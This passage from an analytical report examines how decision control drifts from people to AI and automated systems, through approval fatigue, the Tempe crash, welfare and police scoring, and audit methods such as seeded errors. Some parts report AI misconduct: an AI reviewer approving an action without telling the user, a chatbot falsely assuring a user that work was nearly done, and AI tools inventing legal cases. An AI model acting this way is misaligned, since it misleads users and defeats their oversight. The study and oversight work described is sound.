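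The agent can also help developers by stopping to ask them questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches, which gave the user back some of the decisions about how to do the task. However, Baumann and colleagues, whose data covered several agents and a later period, found that agents rarely stopped to ask. Neither study shows whether the agents asked about the decisions that mattered most.

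### Approval fatigue

Users who approve every step keep control only if they read what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click through so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, a rival coding tool, also write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

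The main figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* is that users approve 97 per cent of requests. Like the loan officer's 0.3 per cent override rate, this figure doesn't show on its own that users aren't reading the requests, since most of the commands may be safe. Better evidence would be how long people look at a request before approving it, or how often they approve a dangerous one. Both companies also had a reason to emphasise the problem, because they were introducing software that reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Approval fatigue is still plausible, since people in cockpit experiments watched reliable machines less closely when they had other work to do.

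Fatigue complicates the comparison between new and experienced users. A new user who approves 200 commands without reading them has no more control than an experienced user who has switched on automatic approval, though she may believe she does. The experienced user at least knows that nobody is checking each step. Switching to automatic approval might therefore barely change who makes the decisions, while leaving the user with a more accurate idea of who does.

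That applies only if the user made the change herself. Anthropic has since made its automatic mode the default for several types of account, so a new user can start without step-by-step approval and never have chosen to give it up. The company reports that this mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, so the change may have made people safer. Anthropic announced the change, but a user who never reads announcements or opens the settings may not know what she could have controlled.

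Settings can also give users the wrong impression of who approves an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With Claude's permissions set to "Needs approval", an AI reviewer sometimes approved an action without telling the user. In one case it allowed Claude to create a draft email. The researchers learned this from technical messages in the browser that an ordinary user would never open. A draft does no harm unless someone sends it, and the test does not show how often this happens. But the user could not have noticed by paying more attention, because the screen indicated that she was giving approval.

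The researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, so users could not approve or deny its individual actions. That gives users less control over each step than Claude's setting appeared to offer, but having no setting is less misleading.

### What workers and daily users say

Many of these figures, including all those on Claude conversations, come from AI companies or from data they chose to share. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel as saying that no independent source can corroborate the companies' reports. Interviews and surveys don't depend on company data and, unlike logs, can also show what people think is happening.

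In 2025 Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week. The workers described 936 real tasks and said how much critical thinking they had done. Those with more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The workers also said they spent less effort gathering information and solving problems, and more checking the AI's answers, fitting them into their work and overseeing the task.

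This does not prove that trust in AI makes people think less, because the researchers asked about confidence and thinking in the same survey, and the nature of the task may explain both answers. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email has good reason to trust it and little to think about. The researchers also noted that some people confused using less effort with thinking less critically. A worker who now checks a draft instead of writing one may still decide the outcome if she would catch a bad draft, but the survey could not test whether she would.

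Other users say that AI has given them more control over their lives. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, recruited mainly because they used chatbots every day. Participants recorded video diaries and gave two-hour interviews in their homes and offices between April and June 2025. The most common experience was feeling more able to shape their own lives. One father in Singapore had not known what to ask about support for his autistic son. After using a chatbot, he felt able to test the clinicians' expertise himself.

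Koh's case shows that control can also move from human experts to the person they advise. He may now depend on the chatbot for his questions, but he used to depend on the clinicians for everything. Agency in this sense also differs from effective control over a single decision. A woman who lets a chatbot write all her work emails may decide less about each email and still get the promotion she wanted.

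These gains mattered more to people than mistakes did. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly assured her that the work was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her leave a religious cult and had raised her from 60 to over 80 per cent of her potential. A medical student gave a different reason for his indifference to errors: "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." So people who keep using an AI do not necessarily believe everything it tells them.

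People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains. One woman, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends, called the chatbot her adviser and her "big sister", and credited it with improving her health and helping her leave her partner. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment among vulnerable users. The people who feel they gain the most may therefore also be at the greatest risk, though they may also benefit the most from advice that is always available.

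Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains could be illusory, or that achieving them could weaken skills people will need later. Several participants shared that worry. Travis, an American who was delighted with the help he got in analysing data, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". Because the study recruited daily users, it left out people who had tried chatbots and given up. Google, which sells a chatbot, paid for the research and employed several of the researchers.

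Interviews can show whether people accept an arrangement, since Rhonda knows better than anyone whether she wants to keep using her chatbot. They are poor evidence about a change that people are supposed to have missed. A participant who says she still makes her own decisions may be right, or she may have missed the change as the theory predicts, and she would give the same answer in both cases. If she says that the AI now decides too much, she has noticed the change. Travis is evidence that some people see a change in themselves, but his case can't show how many others don't.

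Memory makes this harder, because people partly rewrite their earlier views to match their present ones, as the experiment with slanted writing assistants suggested. Beacock and colleagues also interviewed a friend or relative of some participants to check whether participants' accounts of their AI use matched what others saw. One participant, Charmaine, reported that her colleagues thought she now spoke differently and thought more broadly. They could see the change but could not tell whether the new ideas were hers or the chatbot's.

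## Accidents and public offices where a person kept the final say

Logs and interviews rarely show who is responsible when a decision goes wrong. Accident investigators, auditors and courts have to ask that question, and some can demand records that a company or ministry would rather keep private.

### A test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency, so she could overrule the software at any moment.

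*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it. Uber had designed the software not to use emergency braking only to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on Vasquez to act instead.

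A camera inside the car recorded the backup driver looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for about a third of the trip and most of the last six seconds. Phone records show that she was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. Billeaud (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, reports that her lawyers disputed this account and said she was reading work messages on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat.

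The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber at length. About five months earlier, the company had removed the second person from each test car, leaving one operator to note unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's own braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

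Uber could have used its recordings to check how closely its operators watched the road, but supervisors rarely reviewed them, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's recordings, and she had received a performance award in late 2017.

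The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which laboratory experiments had demonstrated decades earlier. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted that she had completed the same route 73 times. The explanation is plausible, but only video of those trips could show whether her attention had declined. She may have watched her phone from the first week, as some people do in cars they drive themselves. Landsberg also accused the company of complacency because it had dropped the second person when the tests were going well. Uber's managers knew that software drove the cars but failed to notice that, for long stretches, nobody was supervising this one.

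### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a complex system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. This protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused crew stalled the aircraft.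 Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes. Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them just when flying became difficult.

Vasquez fits the description only partly, because she had more control than those pilots. The law journal questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly when the car had failed to alert her, but by the NTSB's figures she did not need to. She needed to keep watching through hours in which nothing happened, which the NTSB concludes people do very poorly. She deserves some blame for using a phone when she knew the rules forbade it. But Uber gave her a task that people do badly, then removed both the colleague and the automatic braking that might have made up for a lapse. The NTSB divided the responsibility between them,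 while the criminal courts dealt only with her.

Holding the operator responsible may also do little to keep her alert. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted that they were responsible. But the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over.

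### Sorting the unemployed in Poland

In public offices, applicants are usually the ones at risk, and a mistake may never come to light. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to divide unemployed people into three groups. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that people who seemed likely to find work quickly got little attention, while those with more difficulties but reasonable prospects could apply for the widest range of help. About 30 per cent, including many people with a chronic illness or an addiction, were placed in the third group, to which the job centres could offer almost nothing.

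The software calculated a score from 24 pieces of information. A caseworker entered 16 of them during an interview by choosing from fixed answers, and could then accept the result or change it. Early figures show that caseworkers changed just under 1 in 100 results, and later research put the rate below 4 per cent. AlgorithmWatch attributes this mainly to a lack of time, but also to fear of how supervisors would react if somebody later questioned the decision. Caseworkers had to justify their decision only if they changed the result. TechDispatch (2025), a European Union briefing on human oversight, lists several common mistaken assumptions, including the belief that operators have the authority to decide.

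The government introduced the system because job centres were short of money and staff, and it wanted to tailor help to individual needs, cut inefficiency and make decisions more consistent. Under the earlier arrangement, around 90 per cent of unemployed people belonged to some priority group, so the law gave caseworkers little guidance on whom to choose for scarce places.

The low override rate also makes the caseworkers look more passive than they were. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that caseworkers were critical of the software and sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it. Suppose a caseworker thinks a client needs a training course but expects the software to put him in the group that gets no help. The interview includes a question about the main obstacle to his return to work, with 22 possible answers. If she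 picks an answer that produces a better score and then accepts the result, the records show that she agreed with the computer, although her judgement determined the outcome. A count of overrides doesn't show how often this happened.

Ministry officials influenced the results more than the override rate suggests. Internal documents show that they adjusted the formula on trial data so that about 60 per cent of people would fall into the middle group, with the rest split equally between the other two. In 2015 they adjusted it again, aiming for 70 per cent. They expected this to affect the classification of more than 10 per cent of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people, while caseworkers openly changed fewer than 4 per cent of results. The officials also chose what counted in a person's favour, which in one question included willingness to work without a contract, although Polish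 law requires employment contracts to be in writing.

Much of the control that caseworkers lost therefore passed to people who never met the applicants. Few outsiders could have noticed this, because the ministry kept the formula secret until a campaign group, the Panoptykon Foundation, won access to it in court. Unemployed people also had no way to appeal against the result, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

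State auditors found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 44 per cent of local job centres called it useless in their daily work. In 2018 the constitutional court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which personal data the software could use. The government then abolished the system. The court objected to how the government had made the rules, so its objection would have applied even if caseworkers had overruled the software every day.

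### Scoring danger in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer works through a list of questions, software calculates her level of risk, and the officer then chooses from the protective measures for that level. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, says in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* that officers keep the computed level in 95 per cent of cases, and concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm.

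That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traces a 95 per cent figure to a study from 2014, and The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had only limited data. Even a small percentage can affect many women. If officers raised the level in 5 per cent of cases, they would do so about 4,600 times in a caseload of 92,000. The officer also answers the questions that produce the score, so the score already reflects some of her judgement. And if officers can only raise the score, the override rate leaves out cases where they think it is too high.

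VioGén's defenders say it gives police unbiased help. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of the system, told AlgorithmWatch that it gives more weight to the answers that research has linked most closely to repeated violence, but he would not disclose the formula. The published research on VioGén has been fairly positive, but critics object that the researchers work on the tool with the government.

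In 2022 the software rated Lobna Hemid as low risk and the Madrid police accepted the rating, according to a *New York Times* investigation quoted in Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024). She went home without further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody, was freed the next day and killed her seven weeks later.

Roughly 8 per cent of the women whom the software rated at negligible risk later reported further harm, as did 14 per cent of those rated at low risk. These figures are troubling, but they don't show that officers would have done better alone. Even the best possible predictions would miss some violence, and officers without the software might have missed more. To find out, researchers would need to compare the software's scores with officers' own ratings, made before they saw the scores. The Star's *An algorithm told police she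 was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government has not published comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and has refused to allow an outside audit. Eticas (2024) says it offered the ministry a free, confidential audit, which never took place.

The secrecy makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. After a death, the officer can point to the score, and the ministry can point to the officer's power to raise it. It is also hard for the women to object, since only 35 per cent of those in Eticas' study knew their risk score.

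### Judges who went their own way

Judges in the United States have departed from computed scores much more freely. In Virginia, they receive an estimate of how likely a convicted person is to reoffend and a recommendation based on it, but they choose the sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentences, but that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The system did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

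Age is part of the explanation. Suppose a man of 20 and a man of 45 commit the same burglary. The software rates the younger man as a higher risk, because young people reoffend more often. But a judge may think he deserves a shorter sentence, because he is less mature and so less to blame. In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that judges were regularly lenient with young defendants despite their high risk, and that this helps to explain why reoffending did not fall.

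Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, so the judges may have understood the score and pursued an aim that it left out. Their decisions would count as under-reliance if preventing crime were the only purpose of a sentence. The judges kept much of the effective control, and the public lost some of the safety that the software might have provided.

Judges can also use their control badly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes evidence from Kentucky, where a score was supposed to help more defendants go home before trial. Judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities grew, and releases did not increase overall. In Virginia, Black defendants received harsher sentences than others with the same score. In child welfare, however, some research found that caseworkers' overrides reduced racial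 disparities and improved accuracy. A high override rate is therefore no better evidence of good decisions than a low one.

Virginia's judges also appeared to use the scores less as time went on, so control does not always shift to the machine, even when officials see its advice repeatedly. The contrast with Poland probably has a lot to do with the job. Judges expect to have the last word, while Polish caseworkers had to explain themselves to a supervisor whenever they disagreed with the computer. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, found that oversight depended on policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology, as well as on the limits of human attention.

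### Eighteen cases that did not exist

Generative AI's mistakes, by contrast, are sometimes very easy for a professional to check. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on the conduct of a solicitor in *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a claim for £89.4 million. His client had done legal research with publicly available AI tools and other online sources, and the solicitor used it in court documents without checking it. Of the 45 cases cited in the documents, 18 did not exist. Many of the others did not contain the quoted words or did not support the argument.

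The solicitor had formal authority over what his firm filed, but he seems to have exercised almost no judgement over the citations. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research, and referred him to his professional regulator. As in Tempe, the nearest professional took the blame, but this was not a moral crumple zone, because he could have looked up each case in a few minutes, without having to stay alert for hours in case something went wrong.

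Courts in many countries have dealt with similar filings. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of them, which had grown to several hundred by the end of 2025. The problem is therefore not isolated, but the database can't show how often lawyers who use AI make this mistake, because it doesn't record how many filings they prepared with AI in total. For example, 500 bad filings would be half of 1,000 but only one in 2,000 of a million. The database also leaves out invented cases that nobody caught.

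The same difficulty affects the Tempe crash and the killing of Lobna Hemid, which investigators and journalists examined because someone had died. The NTSB had no reason to investigate the evenings when a test driver looked up in time and braked. A newspaper would also be unlikely to hear of a woman who is alive because the software rated her at high risk when an officer would have sent her home.

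## How a gradual shift can be detected

An organisation can check during its ordinary work, before a death or a court case, whether its staff still make decisions. A log of approvals is not enough, because it does not record what people would have decided if the AI had given different advice or none. Four methods supply part of that missing information: recording a person's answer before she sees the AI's, counting how often she then switches, withholding the AI from some cases at random, and planting errors to see whether she catches them.

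### Recording the first answer

The bank could hide the software's recommendation until the loan officer has entered her own decision. The record would then show her independent judgment of each file, which is enough to distinguish an officer who reads the files from one who only glances at the screen. The main drawback is the extra time this takes, which the bank could limit by asking for a first answer on a random one in 20 files, or 100 of her 2,000 a year.

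An officer who knows that a recommendation is coming may enter a hasty first guess, which makes her look more dependent on the software than she is. The software may also have already influenced her first answer. In the experiment with sad and happy faces, people's first answers moved towards the network's bias.

Asking people for a first answer can also change how they treat the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested. People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction followed it at a rate closer to the ideal than people who saw it straight away. The officer may therefore keep more control on files where the bank measures it by asking for a first answer than on other files.

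### Counting switches

Once the bank has the officer's first answers, it can count how often she switches to the software's answer when the two disagree. This shows how much the advice influences her in the cases where it could change the outcome, and it takes almost no extra work. Some people change their minds whenever they look at a file again, so the bank should also occasionally ask her to reconsider a decision without showing her the recommendation.

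The switch rate can stay the same while control shifts to the software. Suppose she disagrees with the software on 200 files in her first year and switches on 100 of them. In her third year she disagrees on 40 and switches on 20. The rate is 50 per cent in both years, but her first answers now match the software's far more often, perhaps because the software has improved or because using it has changed her own judgement.

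Switching answers after seeing the software's advice can be good or bad. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sorts cases by the first answer, the advice and the final answer. If an officer abandons a right answer for a wrong one because of the advice, the advice has done harm. If she and the software were both wrong from the start, the usual count of accepted mistakes still includes the case as over-reliance, even though the advice did not change her answer.

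### Withholding the AI at random

The bank could switch the software off for a random share of files and compare decisions made with and without it. Because the files are chosen at random, the comparison captures the software's full effect on decisions, including any change in how closely the officer reads. Recording her answer before she sees the software's output would miss that change, since she may already read less carefully when she expects help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) randomly varied whether professional radiologists had AI predictions and found that the predictions did not uniformly help.

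One way to detect a gradual shift is to withhold the software from an officer who reviews applications and see how they decide without it. If the software judges better than the officer, some applicants will get worse decisions during the test. For the same reason, a hospital might test its doctors on old scans instead of live patients. The officer can also see that the software is off and may try harder than usual, so the test may not show how they normally decide.

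A small difference between a person's decisions with and without software is hard to interpret. If a loan officer approves 62 per cent of applicants with lending software and 61 per cent without it, the software may have little influence on her, or she may have absorbed its standards and now apply them unaided. Similar approval rates can also hide differences in who got the loans. The bank would learn more by comparing her unaided decisions over several years, ideally on similar files, to see whether they have moved towards the software's or become less accurate.

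### Planting errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation places among real cases to test whether a reviewer catches it. The bank might alter a recommendation so that it doesn't account for a missed mortgage payment, then stop the loan if the officer approves it. The share of these errors she catches shows how well she checks, regardless of how often the software is actually wrong.

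Other industries already test human reviewers with cases whose correct answers are known. US airport screeners see fictitious weapons on their live X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the examiners already know (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes similar tests for people who review the work of AI agents inside AI companies. Companies have tested their automated monitors with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers behind them.

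Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare reliance drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. In their example, an AI that drafts doctors' emails to patients inserts a small medical error into one email in every thousand, and the system blocks that email if the doctor tries to send it. They would keep drills out of live work where nobody could reliably stop the harm, as in nuclear command. Even a safe drill may make staff anxious, push them towards unmonitored AI tools, or teach them to reject good advice.

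A missed error does not prove over-reliance, because the officer might have missed it without the software too. Hunter and colleagues suggest a trial with about 150 medical students that would include a group without AI. A bank could give some officers the same files with no recommendation. The officer may also have checked the recommendation and still missed the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study of people supervising AI agents whose work contained hidden defects. One program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and a sensible test with cancelled charges would not have revealed the defect. In 35 cases, people's checks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but they did not always deal with it.

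The choice of errors matters as well. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71. Seven errors escaped every system, all of them deletions of information. A bank that plants only wrong figures will not learn whether its officers would notice a missing document, such as an applicant's letter about a hospital stay. The bank should also count false alarms, which Litvak did not measure, because an officer who rejects every recommendation will catch every planted error.

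### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a common definition of appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Guo and colleagues object that this definition mixes up two problems. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or she may follow it at a sensible rate but in the wrong cases.

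They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own first answer. They then compare four scores:

- B is how well she actually does.
- R₀ is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average.
- R is the score of an ideal decision maker who sees both answers and the case, and picks the one more likely to be right.
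- Rᵐ is the best score anyone could reach while following the AI exactly as often as she does.

The most that combining the two could add is Δ = R − R₀. The losses are fractions of that gain:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Suppose two loan officers each disagree with the software on 100 files. On the 60 files from salaried applicants, the software is right 80 per cent of the time. On the 40 from self-employed applicants, the officer is right 75 per cent of the time. Always following the software gives 58 correct decisions and never following it gives 42, so R₀ is 58. The ideal officer follows it only on the salaried files and gets 78 right, so Δ is 78 − 58 = 20.

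| | Salaried files where she follows it | Self-employed files where she follows it | Correct decisions (B) | Best at that rate (Rᵐ) | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal officer | 60 | 0 | 78 | 78 | 0% | 0% |
| Anna | 50 | 30 | 57 | 68 | 50% | 55% |
| Beth | 40 | 20 | 56 | 78 | 0% | 110% |

Beth follows the software on 60 files, the ideal number, but does slightly worse than Anna, who follows it far too often. A bank that watched only the switch rate would think Beth was doing well. Both would have made better decisions by following the software every time.

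Guo and colleagues reinterpreted an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues by separating how often people followed an AI from whether they followed it on the right questions. In that experiment, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help, and Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made them over-rely on it. People did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little by considering their answers as well as the AI's.

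The framework needs a first answer, a known right answer and a choice between two options, so it does not suit a decision such as how much to lend. The ideal score is also hard to estimate when almost every case is unique, because chance patterns can look like real ones and make the estimate too high. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis with similar cases grouped together.

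Neither loss measures effective control, because even an ideal officer might always follow the software. But if the bank repeats the calculation every year, it can use the framework to check whether an officer who follows the software more often is also getting worse at choosing when to follow it.

### An override rate that falls from 12 to 4 per cent

Suppose the bank's officers changed 12 per cent of the software's recommendations last year and 4 per cent this year. The software may have improved, the officers may have come to agree with it, or they may have stopped checking, which can be rational when errors are rare.

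Suppose reviewers overrode about 12 per cent of the software's recommendations last year and now override about 4 per cent. Assume for simplicity that they override a recommendation only when it is wrong, and that they caught 70 per cent of errors last year. The software was therefore wrong about 17 per cent of the time last year. If reviewers still catch 70 per cent of errors, the software's error rate has dropped to about 6 per cent. If its error rate has not changed, they now catch only about 23 per cent. The override rate is the same in both cases, but inserting known errors and measuring how many reviewers catch would show which is true.

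To identify growing agreement between loan officers and an AI system, testers need to insert two kinds of error into the cases the officers review. Some should be plain mistakes, such as an income with an extra zero. Others should be recommendations that the officers would have rejected by last year's standards, such as refusing a loan over a single late payment.

| What happened | Plain mistakes | Recommendations that break last year's standards |
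|---|---|---|
| The software improved | They catch as many as before | They reject as many as before |
| The officers came to share its standards | They catch as many as before | They reject fewer |
| The officers stopped checking | They catch fewer | They reject fewer |

If engineers had instead retuned the software to match the officers, the results would look like the top row. In practice, several of these changes may happen together.

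In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes that AI agents proposed to open-source software. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews, the share in which they requested changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent, and comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written changes to the same projects did not rise over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

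Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: justified trust, pressure of work and habit. They favour habit, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved. All the agents received updates during the period, and the study did not directly measure the quality of their code. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so it does not show whether reviewers spent longer on each change. Planting the same faults in early and late changes would have shown whether the reviewers had become less careful.

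### Comparing with the start

A slower decline in checking would hardly show in the override rate. If the software's error rate stayed the same and the officers' catch rate fell from 70 to 58 per cent over a year, the share of recommendations they override would fall only from 12 to about 10 per cent. The bank can detect such a decline with seeded errors, but how many it needs depends heavily on which months it compares.

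For two periods with catch rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of seeded errors needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5 per cent test, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 if nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of this size, which is called its power. Suppose the catch rate starts at 70 per cent and falls by one percentage point a month.

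| Comparison | Catch rates | Calculation | Seeded errors needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month with the next | 70% and 69% | 7.85 × 0.4239 / 0.0001 | About 33,000 |
| Month 12 with the original baseline | 70% and 58% | 7.85 × 0.4536 / 0.0144 | About 250 |

The number of planted errors needed to detect a change falls with the square of the difference between the rates, so a change 12 times as large needs well under a hundredth as many. A bank with 50 officers who each handle 2,000 files a year sees about 8,300 files a month. To compare neighbouring months, it would have to plant four times as many errors as it has files. To compare month 12 with the start, it could plant errors in 3 per cent of a month's files.

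A bank manager who compares each month's catch rate only with the previous month's could report "no significant change" twelve times in a row while the rate fell by 12 points. Comparing each month with a fixed baseline would reveal the decline. The bank should measure that baseline well and not replace it with last quarter's figures.

Checking against the baseline every month would raise the risk of a false alarm, so the bank should fix its test dates in advance or use a stricter threshold. It could also plant about 100 errors every month and fit a trend line through the whole year. This would take 1,300 planted errors instead of 500, but it could reveal a steep decline sooner.

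The formula treats every seeded error as an independent test. Results from the same officer tend to be similar, so the bank probably needs more seeded errors than the formula gives, and it should spread them over many officers. One officer handles only about 167 files a month, too few for the bank to judge her this way in that time. Rare drills are also slow. At Hunter and colleagues' rate of one email in a thousand, collecting 250 results would take 250,000 emails.

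### Missing baselines and moving targets

Many organisations began measuring only after they had adopted AI, so they have no baseline and can detect only further drift. If the officers' catch rate fell from 70 to 58 per cent before anyone measured it and then settled, every later test will show no change. A bank still introducing its software can do so one branch at a time and compare branches that have it with those that don't. If the software is already in every branch, the bank can ask its officers to decide some files from before its introduction again, without using it, and compare the new decisions with the original ones.

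Tasks and models also change. A new version of the software may make subtler mistakes, so a lower catch rate may mean harder errors rather than weaker checking. The bank can keep one set of seeded errors the same from year to year and add a second set that imitates the current software's mistakes. It can identify those mistakes by following a proposal in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that AI companies record whether people find each defect during review, after review or only once the product is in use. According to the paper, this is increasingly difficult because people and AI often write different parts of the same piece of work. At a bank, some errors will also stay hidden until a borrower defaults.

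Reviewers may realise they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. Practice can also inflate the results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people supervised the agents better in the second round than in the first. If officers get better at recognising planted errors while paying less attention to everything else, the catch rate may hold steady or even rise.

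*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends several of these measures, including planted errors, but cautions that they are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Staff would then have a reason to aim at the score itself. An officer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors might query every unusual file, making honest applicants wait longer for their loans. Reporting results only for whole teams would reduce that pressure, but it would also hide an individual officer who had stopped checking.

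### When no answer is correct

Some decisions have no right answer, such as how blunt a staff appraisal should be or which research project to fund, so nobody can plant an error in them. An organisation can still measure an AI's influence on these decisions by varying its advice at random. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. If an agent favours one of two options at random, people who ignore its advice will choose the favoured option about half the time. Repeating such a test every year would show whether the AI's influence was growing. Because the test gives people slanted advice, an organisation should use it only in exercises or for decisions where it would accept either option.

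Another method is to have people decide again later without the AI. A manager who wrote an appraisal with a chatbot could reassess the same employee's record two months later, with the name removed and without seeing the earlier appraisal. A different verdict would not prove that the chatbot had swayed her, because people also contradict themselves, so she should also repeat some decisions she first made alone. If she reaches the same verdict in 85 per cent of the decisions she made alone but only 70 per cent of those she made with the chatbot, the gap suggests that she would not have reached some of the assisted verdicts herself.

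The delay has to be long enough for her to forget the details but short enough that her circumstances have not changed. The test also fails if the chatbot has already changed her standards, since she would then repeat its verdict without its help. Including some appraisals from before she used the chatbot would help reveal such a change.

The organisation can also ask her whether she still endorses the choice. This tests whether she would have agreed to a shift, not whether one occurred. Her answer may be unreliable, since people in the choice blindness experiments defended photographs they had never chosen. To guard against this, the organisation could show her the chatbot's version and her own first draft without labels and ask which she would sign. It could then ask her again after she has looked through the history of suggestions and edits.

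## Remedies that have been tried

A bank that finds its officers no longer catch planted errors could redesign the screen, choose an assistant that behaves differently or reorganise the work. The law may require some of these changes anyway. Researchers have tested changes to the screen far more often than the other remedies.

### Making people think before they accept

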